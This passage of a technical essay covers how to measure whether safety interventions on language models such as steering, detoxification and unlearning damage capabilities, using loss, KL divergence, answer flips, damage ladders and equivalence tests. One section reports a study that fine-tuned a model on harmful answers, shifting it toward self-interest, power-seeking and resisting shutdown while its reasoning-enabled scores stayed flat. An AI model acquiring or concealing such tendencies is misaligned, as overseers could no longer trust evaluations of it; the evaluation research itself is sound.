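The simplest measure is loss on text that neither model trained on. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens, and perplexity is its exponential. Bits per byte puts the same quantity on another scale by dividing the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens by the length of the text in bytes. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 contribute 1, 2 and 3 bits, which is 0.5 bits per byte if they cover 12 bytes of text. Dividing by bytes allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently.

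Loss has no chance level that can mask damage, and every token contributes to it. A steering vector strong enough to disrupt most predictions will raise it sharply. Loss is less sensitive to narrow damage. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and an intervention cuts the model's probability for those tokens from 0.5 to 0.005. The model can hardly do arithmetic any more, but its average loss rises by only ln(100)/1,000, or 0.0046. A perplexity of 30 would become 30.14.

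Gains on some tokens can also cancel losses on others, leaving perplexity unchanged. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/4 each, its perplexity is 4. If an intervention changes them to 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is still 4. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with the originals on Wikipedia text and found that the changes in the tokens' log-probabilities looked like symmetric noise. They point out that any amount of such noise would leave perplexity unchanged.

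They offer this as an analogy, and it probably overstates the problem. When noise is added to all of a model's log-probabilities and the model rescales them so the probabilities sum to 1, the average loss tends to rise. The rise is small if the noise is small, so perplexity can understate how much a model has changed, but heavy random damage should still be visible.

A higher loss can also be a sign that the intervention worked. If the test text contains insults, a detoxified model should assign them lower probability, which raises its loss. The text should therefore contain little of whatever the intervention was meant to remove.

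### The probability of the correct answer

The same calculation works on a benchmark. For each question, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.30, and after an intervention the correct answer falls to 0.10. The model gets the question wrong both times, so accuracy stays the same, but the log loss on the correct answer rises by one bit.

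Heineman and colleagues compared this measure, in bits per byte, with the usual scores for 1-billion-parameter models. The ratios are signal-to-noise ratios:

| Benchmark | Ratio with the usual score | Ratio with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 |
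| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 |

Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks, with the largest gains on tasks the models could barely do, such as programming. It was not better on WinoGrande, and on CommonsenseQA decision accuracy fell from 68.7% to 65.7%.

This measure can mislead because it ignores the wrong answers. In the earlier example of a steered model, a junk token took most of the probability, and the right answer fell from 0.20 to 0.02 while the wrong one fell from 0.05 to 0.005. The measure therefore rose by 3.3 bits, but the right answer's share of the probability given to the two options stayed at 80%. A large rise in the first measure with no change in this share suggests damaged writing, while a fall in the share suggests lost knowledge. Reporting both for GPT-2 Small would have tested Goyal and colleagues' explanation more fairly than accuracy near chance.

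A continuous measure can't detect the loss of knowledge the model never had. If seeing the question doesn't help a model predict the answer, a change in the answer's probability reflects how well the model predicts that kind of text in general. One way to check is to compare the answer's probability with and without the question, using the ratio that Lu and colleagues used to score answers in the UniDetox tests. The average logarithm of that ratio over the correct answers would measure how much the question helps, which is closer to what a knowledge test is meant to capture.

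### KL divergence and answer flips

KL divergence is the most sensitive of these measures to change of any kind. It is never negative, so changes at different tokens can't cancel, but it doesn't distinguish damage from improvement.

The KL divergence between the unmodified and modified models' predictions is most useful alongside the loss on the same text. If the text were randomly sampled from the unmodified model, the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence, but on text written by people the two can differ. A high KL divergence with little change in loss means that the model's predictions have changed without becoming worse on average. That change could be harmless, or it could be damage to some abilities offset by gains elsewhere.

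Dutta and colleagues argued for using KL divergence in before-and-after comparisons. They studied compression, where researchers had been reporting the same kind of reassuring accuracy table. They quantized five chat models of 6 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2 and Yi families, using several schemes, and tested them on ten tasks. They also removed layers or individual weights from a smaller set of models.

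For most combinations, accuracy stayed within 1 point of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips, and their rate is the churn described earlier. Flips increased with KL divergence, which they calculated over the tokens of the answer options. On MMLU, the rank correlation was 0.981.

Compression corrects almost as many answers as it spoils because the model is less confident in its wrong answers, which makes them easier to change. On MMLU, the largest Llama model's first choice led its second by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Under one 4-bit scheme, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

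Near chance, random changes alone can balance gains and losses. Suppose a model gets 250 of 1,000 four-option questions right by luck, and an intervention makes it switch to a random other option on a fifth of the questions. It loses 50 right answers. It also changes 150 wrong answers, and a third of those (50) become right. The score stays at 25%, as it would whatever share of the answers changed. The other 100 changes are from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues leave such changes out of their flip rate, but for a model near chance, it makes sense to count every changed choice.

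To see whether flips mattered in use, Dutta and colleagues ran the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations graded by GPT-4. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's score fell from 7.43 out of 10 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the compression scheme. They also read its answers and found more mistakes and ignored instructions in the compressed versions. Their written comparison covers only ten of the about 30 prompts with problems, so it illustrates the damage but doesn't measure how common it was.

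The results for smaller models were less clear. The 13-billion-parameter Llama's score rose under some schemes, from 6.52 to as much as 6.86, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to noise in the grading. They found a good correlation between flips and MT-Bench scores only for the larger, more capable models. They describe flips as "only a warning", and there is less reason to treat them as stronger evidence in a model the size of GPT-2 Small.

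### How KL divergence relates to changed predictions

A later paper, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), examines how much change a given divergence represents. It compares 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. Each copy and its original predicted every next token in the same fixed texts. A flip here means that the most probable next token changed, whether or not it was correct.

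Felicio found that flips followed total variation more closely than KL divergence. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. If one model gives two tokens 0.50 each and the other gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the total variation is (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. Across the 802 copies, the share of flipped tokens divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.04 would usually mean about 4% of the top predictions had changed.

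For small changes in probability, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change. If the second model's probabilities move half as far, to 0.625 and 0.375, total variation halves to 0.125, but KL divergence falls from 0.14 to 0.03. A method with half the KL divergence of another therefore changes about 70% as many top predictions.

The flip rate that corresponds to a given KL divergence also depends on the text. In arithmetic problems, a few uncertain tokens account for most of the divergence, while in ordinary prose it is spread more evenly. Felicio compared pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both came from the same original model and were tested on the same text, KL divergence ranked them in the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, it did so in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. KL values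 from two papers are therefore poor evidence about which intervention changed its model more, unless both papers used the same model and text.

Felicio didn't test fine-tuning and warns against assuming that the results carry over to it. Steering and unlearning differ even more from what the study tested. Most compression methods disturb a model's predictions in roughly random directions, while a safety intervention pushes them in a chosen direction. When both models are available, counting the changed predictions directly takes little work and avoids the conversion.

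### Testing on the kind of text the method protects

Even a sensitive measure can understate damage if it is computed on the wrong text. One example is the evaluation of ProFS, a detoxification method that edits a model's weights. To find the directions to remove, Uppaal and colleagues paired toxic sentences with non-toxic ones from WikiText-2. They excluded the direction of the average activation on the non-toxic sentences from the edit, because it seemed to carry common words and basic syntax. They then measured perplexity on another part of the same dataset.

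The method was thus designed to preserve what Wikipedia sentences have in common, and it was also tested on Wikipedia sentences. The test split contained different sentences but the same kind of text, so the 9% rise in perplexity might have been larger on dialogue, fiction or code. The DPO model used for comparison was trained on the same pairs, with the Wikipedia text as the preferred side, so its nearly unchanged perplexity may also understate the damage.

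WikiText-2 perplexity could reveal severe damage. When Uppaal and colleagues left out the protective step, perplexity rose to 94.89, more than three times the unmodified model's, and the model wrote nonsense. But the test could have missed moderate damage to the model's handling of other kinds of text.

Unlearning creates the same risk more directly. Atil and colleagues used WikiText as the retain set when unlearning both dangerous knowledge and toxicity, following the researchers who introduced WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Their retain term penalises the model when its activations on WikiText move away from those of the original model. Low perplexity or KL divergence on WikiText would then show mainly that the penalty had worked. They avoided this by measuring retained ability on MMLU instead.

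Four of the compression methods in Felicio's study used WikiText-2 passages to set their parameters, and two of the test texts came from the same part of that collection. To check whether this overlap affected the results, Felicio repeated the compression with passages from C4, a collection of web pages, and the main pattern held. A safety researcher could similarly repeat the intervention with a different retain set, or measure loss on several kinds of text that the method never used. If loss rises much more on those texts than on the protected text, then loss on the protected text understates the damage.

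### Perplexity of the model's own output

Papers sometimes use "perplexity" to mean how well a second model predicts text written by the changed model, rather than how well the changed model predicts human writing. Uppaal and colleagues, for instance, used the perplexity of generated text to judge fluency when they compared ProFS with other detoxification methods.

The second model usually assigns a high perplexity to incoherent output, as it should, but it assigns a low perplexity to repetitive output. Once a text has repeated the same sentence several times, the model may give each next word a probability of 0.9 or more. The resulting perplexity is about 1.1 or less, far lower than that of good prose. Steering or fine-tuning that traps a model in loops can therefore appear to improve fluency. After UniDetox, OPT-6.7B's output perplexity fell from 17.30 to 10.62, but its accuracy and the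 diversity of its text also fell.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, makes this worse because even an undamaged model can get stuck in a loop. Felicio had to use real Wikipedia continuations for models without instruction training because they looped under greedy decoding.

A fall in output perplexity needs as much explanation as a rise, because the model may have become more fluent or only more predictable. Reading a few dozen outputs will usually show which. The evaluator should also report the unmodified model's output perplexity on the same prompts and a measure of repetition, such as the share of four-word sequences that are distinct.

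### Whether a change in loss or KL divergence matters to users

A small rise in bits per byte may not matter to the people using a model. If loss rises by 2% and they notice no difference, calling it damage seems pedantic. This objection is valid within limits, and Felicio gives a striking example. Two methods of removing weights from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model produced the same KL divergence on arithmetic problems (0.10) and almost the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

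A low divergence is more informative than a high one. If the most probable token changes at some point in a text, the total variation there must be at least half of the original model's lead, meaning the difference in probability between its first and second choices. From this Felicio derives a limit on the share of top predictions that can change. For any threshold h,

share changed ≤ share of tokens where the lead is below h + 2 × average total variation / h

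If 5% of the tokens have a lead below 0.1 and the average total variation is 0.001, at most 5% + 2% = 7% of the top predictions can have changed. The actual share is usually far below this limit. The limit applies only to the test text, with both models given the same preceding tokens. When a model generates its own text, one changed token can alter everything after it.

A high divergence or a higher loss is a reason to investigate, and saying how much it matters requires a link to task performance. Heineman and colleagues use one such link when they predict large models' scores. They measure the loss L on the correct answers to a benchmark for many models and fit an S-shaped curve to their accuracy:

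accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here a and b set the upper and lower levels, L₀ is the midpoint, and k controls the steepness. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so near chance, loss can change a good deal while accuracy barely moves, which is the floor effect. In the middle, a small change in loss can shift accuracy by several points.

How well loss predicts accuracy depends on the benchmark. Heineman and colleagues fitted one curve that predicts loss from model size and training data, and another that predicts accuracy from loss. Together, the curves predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy to within 0.3 points on HellaSwag but were off by 8.4 points on ARC-Challenge. They were fitted to ordinary models at different stages of development, so a model that has lost ability through steering might not have the same accuracy as an ordinary model with the same loss.

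For a safety intervention, the link between loss and accuracy would have to come from measurements of that intervention. A researcher could apply it at several strengths and measure how many points accuracy falls for a given rise in loss. This works only on a task where the unmodified model scores well above chance, such as LAMBADA or ARC-Easy for the smallest models. A curve from a larger model could suggest what to expect in a small one, but relying on it would be unwise because GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B reacted so differently to the same kind of steering.

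## Checking the test on models known to be damaged

A test can miss damage even when the unmodified model scores well above chance and the test has plenty of questions, because the questions may be too easy or may not need the abilities that the intervention harmed. The direct way to find out is to damage the model on purpose and run the test on it. If the score doesn't drop, an unchanged score after a safety intervention is very weak evidence that the model is intact.

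### Assay sensitivity in clinical trials

Drug regulators call this property assay sensitivity. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of a guideline shared with European and Japanese regulators, defines it as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference between two treatments demonstrates this ability, but finding none does not, because two drugs also look alike if neither worked in that trial. The guideline lists depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies among the conditions where sound trials often fail to distinguish a proven drug from a placebo.

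The closest parallel to a preservation claim is the claim that a drug does not cause some side effect. Finding similar rates of the side effect in the drug and placebo groups is not enough, because the trial might have been unable to detect a difference. The FDA guideline says such a trial should ordinarily include a third group, which takes a drug known to cause the side effect. In a preservation check, the unmodified model corresponds to the placebo group, the model with the safety intervention to the group taking the new drug, and a deliberately damaged model to the third group.

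The incentives are also similar. Careless work makes a real difference harder to find, which hurts a company trying to show that its drug beats a placebo but can help one trying to show that two treatments are alike. Similarly, an insensitive benchmark helps a researcher who wants to report that no capability was lost.

The analogy is weaker in two places. Regulators sometimes accept evidence from earlier trials of the same design in place of a third group, but benchmark evidence transfers less easily because a test's sensitivity depends on the model's initial score. MMLU can reveal serious damage to a 7-billion-parameter model and miss it in a 1-billion-parameter one. A trial also looks for a specified side effect, while capability damage could take almost any form, so testing a control that has lost factual knowledge gives little evidence about whether the test would detect lost arithmetic.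 However, damaging a copy of a model raises none of the ethical problems of giving people a harmful drug, and every copy can answer the same questions.

### Building a damage ladder

A damage ladder is a series of copies of the unmodified model, each more damaged than the last. There are several ways to make the rungs, and they do different kinds of harm:

- **Weight noise** replaces each weight w with w + σsε, where s is the standard deviation of the weights in the same matrix, ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the strength. The damage is spread over the whole network.
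- **Pruning** sets a growing share of the weights to zero.
- **Earlier training checkpoints** know less than the finished model but usually still write coherent text, so they are useful for checking knowledge tests. The Pythia models come with many saved checkpoints.
- **Excessive steering** applies the intervention's own mechanism far beyond its intended strength, so the harm probably resembles the harm under suspicion.

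The procedure is then:

1. Decide roughly how large a loss would matter, and place at least one rung near it.
2. Confirm the damage without using the tests under examination, for instance by measuring loss on held-out text and reading some outputs. Otherwise a flat score could mean that the rung was harmless.
3. Run every candidate test on the unmodified model and on each rung, with the same prompts and scoring.
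4. Keep the tests whose scores fall by more than the noise at the rung that matters, and fall further on worse rungs. Do this before looking at the intervention's results, so that nobody can drop a test for giving an unwelcome answer.
5. Run the remaining tests on the changed model and see where its losses fall on the ladder.

Goyal and colleagues accidentally created a positive control when they steered GPT-2 Small at a strength of 2.5. The model's text became incoherent, and most of the benchmarks would have failed step 4.

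The results in step 5 may not all match the same rung. A steered model might match the mildest rung on science questions and the worst one on writing. That pattern, which an average over the tests would hide, suggests the intervention does a different kind of damage from the damage in the ladder's models.

### ProFS without its protective step

A real example of a positive control is ProFS without centering, Uppaal and colleagues' name for the step that spares the average activation on non-toxic sentences. Leaving it out broke GPT-2 Medium, raising perplexity on WikiText-2 to 94.89, compared with 32.50 after the normal edit and 29.70 for the unmodified model.

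The damage was also visible in the generated text. Given "The quick brown fox", the model with the normal edit continued "jumps over the lazy dog", while the model with the uncentered edit continued "urchin (Phacronictes alb". The standard deviation of perplexity over three runs was 14.51 for the uncentered edit and 0.28 for the normal one, so the 62-point gap was far larger than the variation between runs. Perplexity therefore detected this damage. The uncentered edit also got a better toxicity score than the normal one, 9.9% against 26.8%, so it makes sense to run the safety test on the ladder as well.

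One badly damaged model gives only one point of comparison, though. The normal edit raised loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 0.09, and the broken edit raised it by 1.16. Without models damaged to degrees in between, it is hard to say how much harm a rise of 0.09 represents. Uppaal and colleagues didn't need milder versions of the broken edit because they ran the comparison to justify centering, but they could have made some by removing only part of the average direction.

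Heart-safety trials use a similar check. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a stretch of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram, and so raise the risk of dangerous heart rhythms. Regulators worry about increases of around 5 milliseconds. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022) accepts a negative result only if a positive control, a drug known to lengthen the interval, shows a statistically significant increase in the same study. If the control's effect is too large, there may still be doubt about whether the study could have detected 5 milliseconds, so researchers can look at times when the effect is weaker. For a language model, the equivalent control is a damaged model that loses about as much as the evaluator is worried about. If a 3-point loss would matter, detecting a 30-point drop in a control doesn't show that the test could detect the smaller loss.

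### Random controls and null controls

A positive control is a model with known damage. A null control is a model with no relevant change, and it shows how much scores move without one. Papers on model editing often include a third comparison, a random edit of the same size as the real one. This comparison does not check the tests, though it is easily mistaken for one that does.

Shapira and colleagues reduced sycophancy by setting 1,000 selected weights to zero. As a control, they zeroed 1,000 other weights, drawn from the same weight matrices and matched for size in ten bands. Across twelve tests and two models, no score moved by more than 2.4 points. They concluded that zeroing this many weights does not by itself impair the model.

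That is a reasonable conclusion about the size of the edit, since 1,000 weights are only about one in ten million of those eligible. It doesn't show that the tests could detect harm, because an insensitive test would give the same flat result. The random edit is still useful as an approximate null control. After the targeted edit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell by 3.6 points on MMLU and by 3.7 on HumanEval+, a test of Python programming. After the random edit, it fell by 0.4 on MMLU and rose by 0.6 on HumanEval+. The targeted edit may therefore have done some harm to Qwen, though noise is hard to rule out without the question-by-question results.

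The rival treatments in the same study served as unplanned positive controls. The activation steering that cut Llama's TriviaQA score by 41 points also cut its accuracy on a sentiment task with made-up labels by 23 points. But Llama's score on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, did not change, and its HumanEval+ score fell by only 1.2 points.

This evidence is not enough to discard the programming tests. Shapira and colleagues applied the steering vector only at the last token of the prompt. A short factual answer starts right after that token, while most of a program comes well after it, so the steering may not have affected programming ability. A test whose scores stay flat under one kind of damage needs a trial on another kind before anyone drops it.

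### The Calibrated Instrument

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) is the most complete published example of checking the test itself. It measures how computing shortcuts affect a model's written answers. Kaplan gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 220 prompts covering English prose, Chinese prose, Python functions, arithmetic word problems, and harder mathematics and programming problems. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each answer from 1 to 7 without knowing which version of the model had written it.

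In this paired design, the unmodified model answered every prompt twice and each altered version answered once. An altered version's score on a prompt was its rating minus the average of the two unmodified ratings. Averaging keeps a single answer that happens to be poor from making every altered version look good on that prompt.

The first of two null controls compared the unmodified model's two sets of answers, whose true difference is zero even if the judge is biased. The measured difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The second control used speculative decoding, in which a faster model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them under a rule that, in theory, leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Any difference would point to a fault in the software, and this control exposed two such faults during development. In the final run, the difference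 was +0.05. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was −0.14 with an interval that just excluded zero, and Kaplan could not explain why.

For positive controls, the study used early exit, which computes each token with only the first 15 of the model's 28 layers. One version also fully recomputed recent tokens at regular intervals, which is called a refill. Earlier runs had measured losses of 0.59 points with refills and 1.05 without. Kaplan registered these figures as predictions, and the new losses were 1.07 with refills and 1.67 without. The version without refills lost more, as predicted, but both losses were well above the predictions. Kaplan attributes this to a different way of sampling answers and to the addition of harder problems.

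Kaplan also set an equivalence margin of 0.3 points before the run. A version counted as equivalent to the unmodified model only if the 90% interval for its change in score lay entirely between −0.3 and +0.3. The version with weights stored at 4-bit precision passed, with a change of +0.01 points, but the 3-bit version lost 0.70 points and failed.

Together, the altered versions form a real damage ladder. The last three columns count problems solved, as checked by a program.

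| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Change in rating | Arithmetic word problems (of 40) | Harder mathematics (of 27) | Harder programs (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, first answers | – | 40 | 19 | 8 |
| Unmodified, second answers | −0.05 | 40 | 15 | 7 |
| 4-bit weights | +0.01 | 40 | 18 | 6 |
| 3-bit weights | −0.70 | 39 | 12 | 2 |
| Early exit with refills | −1.07 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Early exit without refills | −1.67 | 32 | 4 | 0 |

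The arithmetic word problems would fail the ladder check because they are so easy that a model could lose a great deal of ability before missing one. A model that could solve only 6 of the 27 harder mathematics problems still got all 40 word problems right. A preservation table made up of easy tests can therefore mislead even when no score is near chance. The harder programs are too hard to separate the two early-exit versions, which both score zero. The harder mathematics problems put all the damaged versions in order, but the unmodified model solved 19 the first time and 15 the second, so noise would hide small losses.

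Some of the measures that are easier to compute also did badly. One early-exit answer that had degenerated into a loop had a perplexity of 1.151, lower than the 1.239 of the answer it replaced. The 3-bit model's token probabilities differed more from the original's on English prose than on the harder problems, yet its ratings fell less on prose (0.46 points) than on the harder problems (1.11 points). Prose is often just as good with a different word, but changing a digit in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong.

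The less damaged of the two planned positive controls lost 1.07 points, more than three times the 0.3-point margin, so by the EMA's reasoning it doesn't establish that the judge's ratings would detect a loss as small as the margin. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.84, so with 220 prompts the smallest detectable drop is about 0.16 points, which is below the margin. But that calculation assumes the ratings respond to mild damage, and a more mildly damaged control would have tested that assumption.

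### Measuring known doses of harmful training

A follow-up, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), applies the same approach to changes in disposition, meaning tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, accepting shutdown and declining unneeded power. Its scores don't directly measure whether a model can still do mathematics, but its design also applies to capability checks.

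To create known damage, the study fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share of answers that were subtly harmful, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. The main battery of questions tested for self-interest. The null control compared two sets of answers from each of 40 versions of the model, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, as chance would predict. The positive control, a model trained entirely on harmful answers, gave the aligned response 12 percentage points less often than one trained entirely on correct answers.

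Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, and this turned out to matter more than the dose. The table gives the change in aligned responses, in percentage points, compared with the model trained on correct answers:

| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

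With reasoning on, the scores at the first three doses were indistinguishable from the score at zero. Kaplan had independent evidence that the model had changed: at the 75% dose, a reading of its internal activations for power-seeking had already moved 71% of the way to its final value. The flat scores accurately described the model's behavior with reasoning on, but they would have misled anyone who took them to describe its weights. A single positive control at the 100% dose would have passed the test without revealing this. The same could happen in a capability check if the evaluator's prompt lets a model work around damage that shows up when users ask for quick answers.

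A claim that an intervention preserved capability needs the unmodified model as its reference, because the claim also covers harm from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. Kaplan compared two fine-tuned models to isolate the effect of the harmful answers, but that comparison leaves out any harm that fine-tuning did to both.

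The second study omitted some parts of the first. Kaplan reports how large a change could go undetected, but says the reference bounds, including one of ±5 points, were not fixed before the measurements. The minimum detectable change ranged from about 3 to 11 points on the two main batteries, and these figures apply only to the questions and models tested.

The first study names safety filtering among the changes that the method could assess, but a safety researcher would have to supply new controls. For steering, a good null control is to run all the steering code at a strength of zero, which should leave the answers unchanged apart from sampling and rounding. For unlearning, the researcher could run the whole procedure with a learning rate of zero, then save and reload the model. Excessive steering or too many unlearning steps would provide the positive controls.

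### Expressing damage as lost training compute

Most readers can't tell whether a loss increase of 0.05 is serious. One remedy is to ask how much less training would have produced an equally weak model. Loss usually falls along a power law as training compute C grows, L = A × C^(−α), where A and α are constants fitted to a series of undamaged models. If an intervention raises the loss from L to L′, the equivalent compute is

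C′ / C = (L / L′)^(1/α)

Suppose α is 0.05 and the loss rises by 2%. The ratio is (1/1.02)^20, or 0.67, so the model now predicts text about as well as one trained with two-thirds of the compute.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses this conversion in work on removing knowledge from a model's training data. It trains baseline models on unfiltered data with different amounts of compute and finds the amount that would match a filtered model's loss. Dividing that amount by the compute used to train the filtered model gives the paper's "relative compute slowdown". If a filtered model trained with 10 units of compute only matches a baseline trained with 2, the ratio is 0.2. The paper calculates this ratio on the subject being removed, where a low value means that the filtering worked. On text that the model should still handle well, the same calculation would measure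 damage.

*DETER* (2026), which suppresses medical knowledge during training, provides the kind of measurement this check needs. It compares several removal methods by their loss on held-out educational web pages, relative to a model trained without filtering. Baselines trained with less compute would show how large a cut in training compute each difference corresponds to.

The compute estimate depends heavily on α. ProFS raised GPT-2 Medium's loss on WikiText-2 from 3.39 to 3.48, or 2.7%. That is equivalent to training with about 59% of the compute if α is 0.05, but 77% if α is 0.10. These percentages are illustrations, because α has to come from models of the same kind tested on the same text. With α at 0.05, the broken edit would be equivalent to training with less than 1% of the compute, which is so far outside the usual range of baselines that it shows little more than that the model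 was ruined.

Checkpoints from the model's own training can stand in for a set of baselines and take less compute, but they tend to understate the damage. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes the loss drop. A checkpoint saved halfway through therefore has a higher loss than a model trained on a full schedule with half the compute. As a result, the damaged model's loss will match a later checkpoint than it should, and the intervention will seem to have undone less training than it did.

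Equivalent compute is easiest to interpret when the damage is general. An undertrained model is a little worse at most things, while an unlearned model with the same loss may have lost one subject completely and kept the rest. Comparing the two on the tests that passed the ladder check would show whether "trained with 60% of the compute" fairly describes the changed model.

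## Testing that harm is smaller than a declared margin

Even a test that reliably catches deliberate damage can't show that an intervention caused no loss, because every score has some error. A claim that capability was preserved therefore needs an equivalence margin, the largest loss that the researchers will accept as negligible. If they declare the margin before running the test, the result can prove the claim wrong. Without a declared margin, readers have to choose their own limits, and they will disagree.

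### A dispute over "little-to-no degradation"

Anthropic met this problem in its research on persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. One technique, preventative steering, adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that training is less likely to build the trait into the weights. Anthropic's summary reported "little-to-no degradation" in capabilities, measured by MMLU. A reader objected that a steering strength of 1.0 cut the model's score for expressing evil from about 90% to about 50%, but also cut its MMLU accuracy from about 58% to about 50%, which the reader compared to the score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

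These figures are approximate, but a fall from 58% to 50% would remove about a quarter of the model's above-chance score. Noise could hardly explain a fall that large, because the standard error of the difference on all 14,042 MMLU questions would be about 0.6 points even without pairing.

Both sides could accept every number and still disagree, because the disputed sentence gave no limit on the loss and didn't say which steering strengths it covered. With a declared margin of 2 points, the claim would have failed at a strength of 1.0, though it might have held at weaker settings. With a margin of 10 points, it could have held, but readers would have known that "little-to-no" allowed the model to lose 30% of its above-chance score. A developer might reasonably decide that a less malicious model is worth an 8-point loss, but that wouldn't show that capability survived.

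### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the two models are equally accurate and looks for evidence against that. An equivalence test starts by assuming that they differ by at least the margin, so the researchers have to produce evidence of similarity. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST):

1. Declare a margin m.
2. Run both models on the same questions, and calculate the drop in accuracy and its paired standard error (SE).
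3. Check that the data rule out a loss as large as m, which requires drop + 1.645 × SE < m.
4. Check that they also rule out a gain as large as m, which requires drop − 1.645 × SE > −m.
5. Claim equivalence only if both checks succeed.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true difference can't be both below −m and above +m.

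The table applies a 2-point margin to four invented results on MMLU, with churn at 14%.

| Questions | Observed drop | 90% interval for the drop | Significant at the usual 5% level? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | 0.5 | −0.8 to 1.8 | No | Yes |
| 2,164 | 1.0 | −0.3 to 2.3 | No | No |
| 14,042 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 14,042 | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 | Yes | No |

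Many preservation tables look like the second row. The drop isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a loss larger than the margin, so the researchers can't claim equivalence. In the third row, the loss is real but small enough to accept.

Inconclusive results like the one in the second row are common. Singh applied a 2-point margin to the 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Among the older, volunteer-made models, 4.9% of comparisons passed the equivalence test and 26.5% showed a significant difference, but 69.2% did neither. For the vendor's more recent models, 77.7% did neither. Compression had become gentler, but most of the tests were still too small to establish either equivalence or a difference.

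### Testing for harm alone

A preservation claim is usually about losses, so a researcher may not need to rule out gains. Dropping step 4 leaves a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the changed model is worse by less than the margin. A model whose score rose by 5 points would fail an equivalence test with a 2-point margin but could easily pass a non-inferiority test. Raj's procedure for choosing a steering strength, which tolerates losses of 1, 3 or 5 points, is a test of this kind.

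A non-inferiority test fits the question better, but it does not flag large gains, which still need explaining. When steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 12 points, the most likely reason was that the evaluator's script could parse more of the model's answers. The safest course is therefore to test for non-inferiority and investigate any gain larger than the margin.

### How many questions the test needs

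Singh gives a formula for planning the test:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / margin²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate, and the 0.842 comes from the 80% power requirement. For MMLU, with median churn of 14% and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.14 / 0.02², or 2,164 questions. Treating the two runs as independent samples would raise this to 7,727. Because the margin is squared, a 1-point margin needs 8,656 questions and a 3-point margin needs 962.

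These figures assume that the intervention did no harm. If the true loss is 1 point and the margin is 2, only 1 point separates them, so the test again needs about 8,700 questions. The number of questions needed grows without limit as the true loss approaches the margin. A researcher who expects a small loss should subtract it from the margin before using the formula.

Singh presents 2,164 as the number of questions needed for TOST, but the formula fits the non-inferiority test better. With that many questions and a true difference of zero, each of TOST's two one-sided tests fails 20% of the time, so both succeed only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 3,000 questions, calculated by replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula.

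If the researcher can't use enough questions, Singh allows them either to widen the margin and state it in the report, or to report the difference and its interval without claiming equivalence. Widening the margin is reasonable while the test is being planned, but not after the results are in, because a researcher could then always find a margin that the model passes.

### Why a fixed margin fails near chance

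A margin of 2 points is strict for a strong model but loose for one that scores near chance. If a model scores 28% on four-option questions, where chance is 25%, the margin allows it to lose two thirds of its 3 points above chance. If it scores 26.5%, it has only 1.5 points to lose, so with enough questions a copy reduced to guessing would usually pass.

One remedy is to set the margin as a share of the unmodified model's above-chance score. The next table uses one tenth as an illustration, because the right share depends on what the model is for. The last column uses Singh's formula with 14% churn.

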